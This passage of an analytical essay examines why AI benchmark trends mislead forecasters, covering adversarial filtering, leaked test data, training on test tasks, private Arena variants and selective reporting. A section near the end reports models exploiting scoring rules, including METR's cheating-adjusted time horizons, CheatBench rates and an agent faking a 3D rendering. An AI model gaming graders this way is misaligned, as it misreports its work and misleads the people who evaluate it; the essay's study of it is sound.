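Here *κ* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that better separate strong from weak answerers. *δ* measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of success, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. A positive score means the question is harder for models than for people.

The researchers applied AdvScore to four question sets, using more than 9,000 human answers and ten models. Bamboogle, designed to defeat models, scored −0.21, so by then it was easier for skilled models than for skilled people. FM2 scored −0.07, TrickMe 0.13, and AdvQA, the researchers' own set, 0.31. AdvQA's lead is not very surprising, because its question writers competed for prizes based on AdvScore.

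The results over time are more useful for forecasting. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the sets in 2020, but its score then fell sharply, and Bamboogle and FM2 have been below zero since 2022. Whether a question is "hard for AI" depends on the models of a particular year, so human answers provide a reference point that doesn't change with the models. The drawback is that collecting these answers takes many people. Sung and colleagues needed 172 people for AdvQA's 182 trivia questions. HLE would need specialists in over a hundred subjects, each of whom could judge only a small part of the exam.

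### The effect on a trend

Like choosing tasks that models are about to master, filtering makes AI look less capable than it is when the benchmark launches, and makes the later rise in scores look too steep. To see how large both errors can be, suppose in the invented example that a better model solves the easier half of the questions with probability 0.95 and the harder half with probability 0.65, and that a later model solves them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.89.

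| Model | All 100 questions | The 40 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary, filtering run | 60% | 0% |
| Adversary, run again | 60% | 37.5% |
| Better model | 80% | 69% |
| Later model | 94% | 90% |

From the adversary to the better model, the score on all questions rises by 20 points. The score on the kept questions rises by 31 points if measured from the second run and by 69 if measured from the filtering run. For the later model, the scores on all questions and on the kept questions differ by only 4 points. The bias is therefore worst in a benchmark's first year or so, when people have few other points to plot and are most likely to be impressed by a large gain.

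Very hard filtered sets can behave differently at first. If no model has any real chance on the questions, the score stays near zero while ability improves, and the trend is too flat before it becomes too steep. In both cases a forecast that relies on the early scores of a single filtered benchmark is unsafe. (A combined index that estimates how hard each benchmark is can allow for some of this.)

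The forecaster can reduce the bias by leaving the adversaries out of the trend line, since the filter distorts their scores most, although close relatives of an adversary may still score too low. If the adversaries have to stay in, the benchmark's maker should run them again on the finished test, as HLE's organisers did. This removes the effect of bad luck, but the test still over-represents the adversaries' lasting weaknesses.

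A better correction is to publish scores on a random sample of the candidate questions, drawn before filtering. In the invented example, the adversary would score 37.5% on the 40 kept questions and 75% on the 60 discarded ones, and the average weighted by the number of questions is its true 60%. The maker would have to pay experts to check questions that seem too easy for the benchmark, but a fairly small sample would be enough. Also testing each new model on that sample would show how much of its gain on the filtered test extends to ordinary questions in the same field.

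## How much of a rise in scores comes from leaked test data?

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where most popular benchmarks are also available.

Test material can reach a model by several routes:

- Someone posts the benchmark's questions and answers online, and a developer collects the page along with millions of others.
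- The training data contains a paraphrase of a test question, or a different problem with the same solution.
- The solutions were public before the benchmark existed. Many coding benchmarks reuse old bugs from open-source projects, whose fixes and release notes are online.
- A model with web access looks up the answer during the test.

Looking up answers during a test inflates a model's score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because the answers never enter the training data. Searching that data can't reveal the lookups, so evaluators have to block web access or read the logs of what the model did.

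### Searching the data and questioning the model

The simplest check is to search the training data for strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. Developers can then remove the matches. Outsiders can run the same search on public collections of training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, overlapped heavily with one such collection, DCLM-baseline. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the share was 32.6%. This method misses paraphrases, outsiders can't use it on the private data behind most leading models, and a match doesn't prove that the model's score went up.

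Researchers without access to the training data can look for leaked questions in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. An exact copy is very strong evidence of a leak, but a leaked question can raise a model's score even if the model can't reproduce it, so these percentages are minimums.

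The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These losses overstate the effect of the detected leaks, because a model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. If each model would have earned 70% of its lost points without the leaks, ERNIE would score about 80 and still be narrowly ahead.

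*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of a deliberate leak. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average to 61.2%, so in this case adding a large amount of ordinary data raised scores more than leaking the benchmarks did.

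### Paraphrases in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied leaks that checks for overlapping text miss. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. They counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the question.

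The researchers took a 1% sample of Olmo 3's initial training data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They converted this text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. For each test question, they retrieved the closest training examples and used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to check whether these were true duplicates.

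Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

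The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces one. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of the closest matches, far more than its errors could explain. For CodeForces, the judge checked 100 candidates per problem from each training dataset. If it wrongly accepted 1 in 100, about 63% of the problems would have at least one false match in any given dataset. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs to reduce such errors. They also note that the judge missed some real duplicates and that they searched only a small part of the initial training data.

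Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Exact copies and new versions of the questions had similar effects. Accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed at about 28%. The researchers use the term "shallow generalization" for this pattern, in which a model improves on the whole benchmark but not on similar ones. TrueDetective is weak evidence that the gains don't extend to similar benchmarks, since the model's score was close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing.

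Results differed on the other benchmarks. Training on altered versions of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP and by 12 points on HumanEval, so part of the gain carried over to another test.

The researchers also tested the level of contamination they had estimated for MBPP, where about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. On the other 125 questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. This level of contamination is realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble a lot of ordinary code. The researchers found no duplicates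 of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

They warn readers not to use their work to dismiss AI progress. They think the results suggest that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory." A model that has learned to solve MuSR problems in general can solve ones it has never seen, but it is a mistake to treat its score as a measure of reasoning as a whole.

### Writing a fresh twin of an old test

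Another approach is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

The researchers tried to make the new problems, GSM1k, as difficult as those in GSM8K. They asked for problems with the same numbers of solution steps and discarded some to match the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

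Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a gap at almost every size. Leading models showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its new problems.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that leaked questions explained the whole gap. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model had a large gap but showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of it. Another group had found a few GSM8K questions in its training data, yet its models showed almost no gap.

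Later researchers also found gaps in smaller models. According to *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the SDAR-Chat models scored 2% to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers altered the numbers in GSM8K problems. The gap in reasoning errors was 6% for the small Gemma 2 2B and about 1% for GPT-4o, while two other small models did slightly better on the altered problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a gap on GSM1k could also mean the new problems are harder in some way that nobody controlled for.

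Twin tests can also miss contamination. In the MuSR experiment, the unseen half of the benchmark was a near-perfect twin of the leaked half. After training on exact copies of the leaked questions, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the leaked half and 87.3% on the unseen half. A twin test would have shown a gap of only 0.6 points, although the leak had raised both scores by more than 20 points. A small gap therefore shows that a model hasn't just memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the model's ability extends beyond that type of problem.

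### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

A model can't have memorised questions that appeared after its training data ends, so researchers can compare its scores on older and newer questions. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) did this with a weekly puzzle series and found no statistically significant difference in scores between puzzles from before and after December 2024. The method fails if the newer questions happen to be easier or harder, and it can't detect practice on older questions of the same type. It also can't detect a model looking up answers, since the new questions may be online by the time of the test.

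Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models instead of questions. Models released before 6 February 2025 couldn't have trained on the questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but later ones could. Later models are also generally better, so the researchers used scores on MATH-500, an older mathematics test, to predict how well each model should do. With *y* for a model's accuracy on AIME 2025 and *m* for its accuracy on MATH-500, they fitted

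log(y/(1−y)) = α + β × log(m/(1−m)) + γ × D

where *D* is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for the others. The logarithms put both scores on a scale without a ceiling. *γ* is the extra success of later models on AIME 2025 beyond what MATH-500 predicts. If *γ* were 0.4, for example, a model with a predicted score of 50% would get about 60%.

Across 90 models, the estimate of *γ* was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores, though they could not rule out a modest effect. The test would miss contamination that raised scores on both benchmarks. It would also miss the effect of practice on earlier AIME papers, which models on both sides of the cutoff could have had. A clearly positive result would not have proved a leak either, because new training methods might help more with hard competition problems.

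### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination had its most visible effect on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Its fix must pass hidden tests that the original fix passed, without breaking anything else.

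Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon used this set to advertise new models. Progress then slowed, and the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

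OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
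- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The share is high partly because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with. That share is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve these without leaked information, a model without it could score at most about 84%, so the slowdown in score gains near 80% may have come largely from the test.

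GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had been exposed to the project's release notes, which mentioned the parameter. If such exposure explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, as much as the frontier score had gained in six months. OpenAI published this kind of evidence for only one of the 31, so 6 points is closer to an upper limit for these tasks than to an estimate.

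OpenAI then looked for signs that models from three companies had seen the test data. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to output what they had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI gave examples rather than counts, so the audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material but not how much this raised their scores.

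On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since contaminated tests can make a company's rivals look better. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same search had found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

That recommendation lasted about five months. The frontier score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. This time OpenAI gave faulty tasks, not leaks, as the reason. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't recalculate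 old scores on the sound tasks.

### When leaks bend a trend

A simple model helps to separate level errors from slope errors. Let *a* be the accuracy a model would have without leaks, and *k* the share of its remaining mistakes that leaks correct. Its measured score is

score = a + k × (1 − a)

A leak that corrects a fraction *k* of a model's mistakes inflates its score by *k* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's true accuracy. For a fixed *k*, the inflation shrinks as the model improves because there are fewer mistakes left to correct. In this invented example, true accuracy rises by 10 points a year, and the growing leak has a *k* of 0 in the first year, then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the next three.

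| Year | True accuracy | Constant leak (k = 0.2) | Growing leak | Growing leak, new test in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 70% | 76% | 79% | 70% |

A constant leak makes every score too high but doesn't exaggerate progress. Here the measured error rate is always four-fifths of the true one, so stronger models gain less from the leak, and the measured score rises by only 8 points a year when the true score rises by 10.

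A growing leak makes the trend in scores too steep. The score rises by 13 points a year, and a line fitted to it would reach 90% about 10 months after year 4, whereas true accuracy would reach it two years after year 4. Replacing the old benchmark in year 4 with a fresh one of equal difficulty removes the inflation but makes a year of steady progress look like a gain of 2 points. A forecaster who joins the two series without correcting for the change will wrongly conclude that progress slowed.

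Some evidence suggests that leaks grow as a benchmark ages. *Infini-gram mini* reports that new benchmarks gradually turn up in more recent training text. ARC-Challenge had 17 times as many contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline as in the Pile, an older and smaller collection, but MMLU had only 1.1 times as many. For most benchmarks, a single web crawl from January 2025 contained fewer contaminated questions than DCLM-baseline, so the amount of text matters as well as its date. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two versions of Kimi, a Chinese model, on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. The newer version's output included what appeared to be hidden grading rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older version. An automatic judge made these counts, and a single pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

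The effect also depends on which questions leak. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy questions are more likely to end up in training data than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer people see. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same pattern on CodeForces, where easier problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. A strong model would solve most easy questions anyway, so these leaks should mainly help weak models. If so, contamination inflates a benchmark's early scores more, and its later scores less, than one would expect from the number of leaked questions.

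This may help explain why leading models often lose little on new tests written to match old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the original test out of the training data for that model alone, and more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems too. Anthropic found most of the questions in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, in its training data, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Yet when Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions, all the models it tested scored slightly higher on the new versions.

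### Why a contaminated test can still rank models

If leaks help all models to the same degree, the formula above gives scores that are too high, but models with higher true accuracy still score higher. Even unequal leaks don't change the order if the models' true accuracies differ enough.

Developers can check how much leaked test data raises a score by leaving out questions that a model may have memorised. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic did this for three versions of SWE-bench with stricter and looser definitions of memorisation, and Claude Mythos Preview kept a large lead throughout. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* notes that Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its margin over Opus 4.6 after suspect problems were excluded. But it objects to comparing Opus 4.7's 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro with the 58.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because Anthropic didn't publish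 the score without the suspect problems. Two models from the same company were probably trained on similar data, so a comparison between them is more reliable than one that shows a narrow lead over a competitor's model.

The date a forecast gives depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. *How good is Mythos?* gives a rough idea of the possible error in time. It puts Claude Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, where memorisation is a concern, and a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. Even if memorisation caused the entire difference between those figures, it would have made the model look only one or two months more advanced on SWE-bench Pro.

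## What do laboratories do to score well on prominent tests?

Even without leaked questions, a laboratory can raise its scores by preparing its models for the benchmarks that it knows customers, investors and journalists watch, because it also knows roughly what those tests contain. It can also choose which results to announce. Most of these practices break no rule, and some make the models better.

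Researchers often use Goodhart's law to explain the danger of targeting benchmarks. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

With benchmarks, the pattern is that better models get higher scores. Anyone who reads a score as a sign of ability makes several assumptions, which laboratories can undermine in different ways:

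- The test tasks represent a wider kind of work. Training on tasks of the same type weakens this assumption, and building practice environments that imitate the test weakens it further.
- The score is a fair measurement of the model that people can use. This may fail if a laboratory tests many private variants and publishes the best result.
- The announced scores are typical of all the model's scores. This fails if a laboratory announces only the favourable ones.

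Training on the type of task at least teaches the model something, whereas choosing which results to announce doesn't change the model at all.

### Training on the type of task

Language models first learn to predict text, which prepares them poorly for benchmarks. Developers therefore add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives better benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They ask how much it distorts comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as cheating.

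They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then on mention practices of this kind. With *A* for accuracy and *C* for the computation spent on initial training, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, and *c* marks the amount of computation at which models begin to exceed it. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

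The researchers then trained all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Older models improved a lot, in some cases from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little, probably because they had already been trained on similar data.

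Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to some older models, those models gained a lead of roughly the same size over the rest. The lead disappeared once the researchers gave every model the practice.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. In the usual version of ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear lead in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options as in an ordinary multiple-choice exam. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when they no longer had to choose from a list. Newer models were therefore better at multiple-choice exams, but their lead didn't necessarily reflect greater knowledge. Memorised answers probably don't explain the difference, since the questions were the same in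 both formats.

This matters for trends because the practice was unevenly spread over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best accuracy at each level of computation had improved since November 2023. When they gave every model equal practice, the improvement was a sixth as large.

That is a large error in the slope, but it applies to progress at a fixed amount of computation. Developers were also training models with more computation, which raised scores even after the correction. The experiment covered fairly small models from before mid-2024. It can't show how much of the progress since then came from practice, because nearly all developers now do some practice.

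Practice can also change the shape of a trend. Without it, models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one seventeenth as many. A sudden jump on a chart may therefore partly reflect when developers began training models for the test.

### Building practice environments

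AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, so developers train them in environments where the agent can run commands and a program can check the result, rather than only on lists of questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a command line. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, to look for copied passages, near-duplicates and close paraphrases.

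Such a check protects well against contamination. But it isn't meant to remove tasks that practise the same skills, so it can't show whether a higher score reflects broad improvement or familiarity with one kind of exercise.

Singh and colleagues tested how far the gains from such practice carry over to other tests, using data from Chatbot Arena. On this website, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, respectively. On MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

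The practice helped a great deal on Arena prompts but not at all on MMLU. MMLU is a harsh comparison, though, because there is little reason to expect practice at pleasing chatbot users to improve a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, also objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in live voting.

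### The 14 tasks behind a year of progress

METR's time horizon is an obvious target for this kind of practice. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay, points out that leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Short public descriptions show what the tasks are about. Most tasks of roughly this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and a laboratory could buy or generate practice material for both.

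With so few tasks, a small improvement can have a large effect. One extra success in 14 raises the success rate in that range by about 7 points. If these tasks alone determined METR's curve, with a *β* between 0.8 and 1, one extra success would lengthen the horizon of a model at 50% by 33% to 43%, and two would roughly double it. The real effect is smaller because METR also fits the curve to shorter and longer tasks. But a commenter on the essay noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5, though their average scores were 75% and 70%. A five-point gain in average score, whether from general ability or from practice, can therefore roughly double the horizon.

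The essayist argues that METR measures skills laboratories are already working on, so the trend may not apply to other work. The essayist doesn't accuse any laboratory of aiming at METR's chart. Laboratories have commercial reasons to improve at the same skills, and OpenAI has said that it targets them for its Codex coding models.

The essay also suggested that METR's choice of a logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves give an exponential trend too, and another reader found a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The essayist then agreed that the overlap between METR's topics and the laboratories' priorities was the more serious problem. One of the original METR researchers put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the measure. METR has since enlarged the suite, which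 makes individual tasks matter less but doesn't remove the overlap in topics.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Near the end of development, a laboratory usually has several versions of a model that are about equally good overall. It can try them all on a prominent test and release the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues found that companies did this on a large scale in Chatbot Arena. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories that were tested between January and March 2025.

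Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength π and sets the chance that system *i* beats system *j* at

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A 100-point lead on Arena's published scale corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. The method assumes each score is an ordinary measurement of one system. If a company submits many variants and keeps only the best result, it selects partly for ability and partly for luck.

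To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' or laboratories' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in Arena, as they acknowledge.)

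Arena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit noise by choosing the best of several scores. The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests gains of 50 to 100 points from 10 to 20 variants, but their descriptions of it are inconsistent, and Arena says the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's expected share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%.

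Arena is probably right that luck plays a small part in the long run. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived after release. New votes should reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove the gain from picking the variant that voters actually prefer. Arena considers this gain a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It also denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

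Forecasters need to know whether voters prefer a variant because it is more capable, and Meta's Llama 4 shows that they can prefer one for other reasons. In April 2025, its Maverick model reached second place on Arena's leaderboard, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement quoted in *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

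Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and has said he had little to do with Meta's language models by then, but his account fits what Arena found.

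Two scores may both be correct but come from different versions of a model. A forecaster who treats them as the results of one system will overestimate that system.

### Choosing which results to announce

A laboratory can also run many benchmarks and announce only some of the results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model.

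Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only about 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

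These figures show that readers can rarely compare two new models from their announcements alone. They don't prove that developers hid bad results, because Baack and colleagues couldn't see unannounced scores. A developer may also be alone in using a benchmark because its model has an unusual purpose. The dataset also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report more results.

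Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how developers can choose favourable test conditions as well as favourable tests, for example by giving one model more worked examples than a rival.

Selective announcements distort the trend in frontier scores on a single benchmark less than one might expect, because developers readily announce records. The greater risk lies in choosing which benchmarks to follow. Suppose that scores on ten benchmarks rise by 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points a year. The average gain is 11 points, but a reader who sees only the three fastest will calculate 18. Baack and colleagues found that mathematics and coding benchmarks became less common in announcements during 2025, while agent benchmarks became more common. Saturation may explain much of this shift, but the shift still replaces benchmarks whose scores have levelled off with ones whose scores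 are rising.

### Models that exploit the scoring rule

A model can also pass a test without doing the task as intended. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens any behaviour that passes the automatic marking, including shortcuts. The model may then use similar shortcuts in a benchmark, such as finding a hidden answer key. This is an example of Goodhart's law in training, and it can happen without anyone at the laboratory intending it.

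METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
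| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023, that is about 20 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

A horizon that is supposed to measure ability to do the work should not count cheats as successes, but undetected cheats are counted that way and inflate it. The usual rule of counting detected cheats as failures can make a model look too weak, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. Excluding these attempts avoids both errors but removes several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

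The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates come from a test designed to study cheating, so they can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. But the large differences suggest the same loophole could help one company's model much more than another's. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, says simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

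It isn't clear that cheating is increasing. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat, which would distort the trend in scores as well as their level. Britain's AI Security Institute found that each of five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But the rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, which shows no upward trend. The rates alone don't show how much cheating distorts the trend in capabilities, because a few shortcuts on very long tasks can affect a time horizon more than many on short ones.

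### Does practice produce real skill?

Training a model on thousands of varied programming tasks may simply make it better at programming. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses how far this kind of training carries over. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. This may be because models' general ability is improving, or because companies buy training data for each field separately. If the second explanation is right, forecasters can learn little from benchmark progress about work that companies haven't trained models to do.

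Epoch has some evidence that models' skills carry over to tasks they weren't trained on. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These findings are good evidence that models can do more than repeat what they practised. They are weaker evidence about work that differs more from the training tasks, where Epoch considers it less clear whether skills carry over, especially when the work is hard to check.

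The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. Mazeika told IT Brew that the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of them a year earlier, and that top models now complete about a fifth. People judge the results, so a model can't succeed just by satisfying an automatic grader. However, the researchers first noticed cheating on this benchmark, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The gain is hard to attribute to targeting, but it may be somewhat exaggerated.

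### Why rankings may survive

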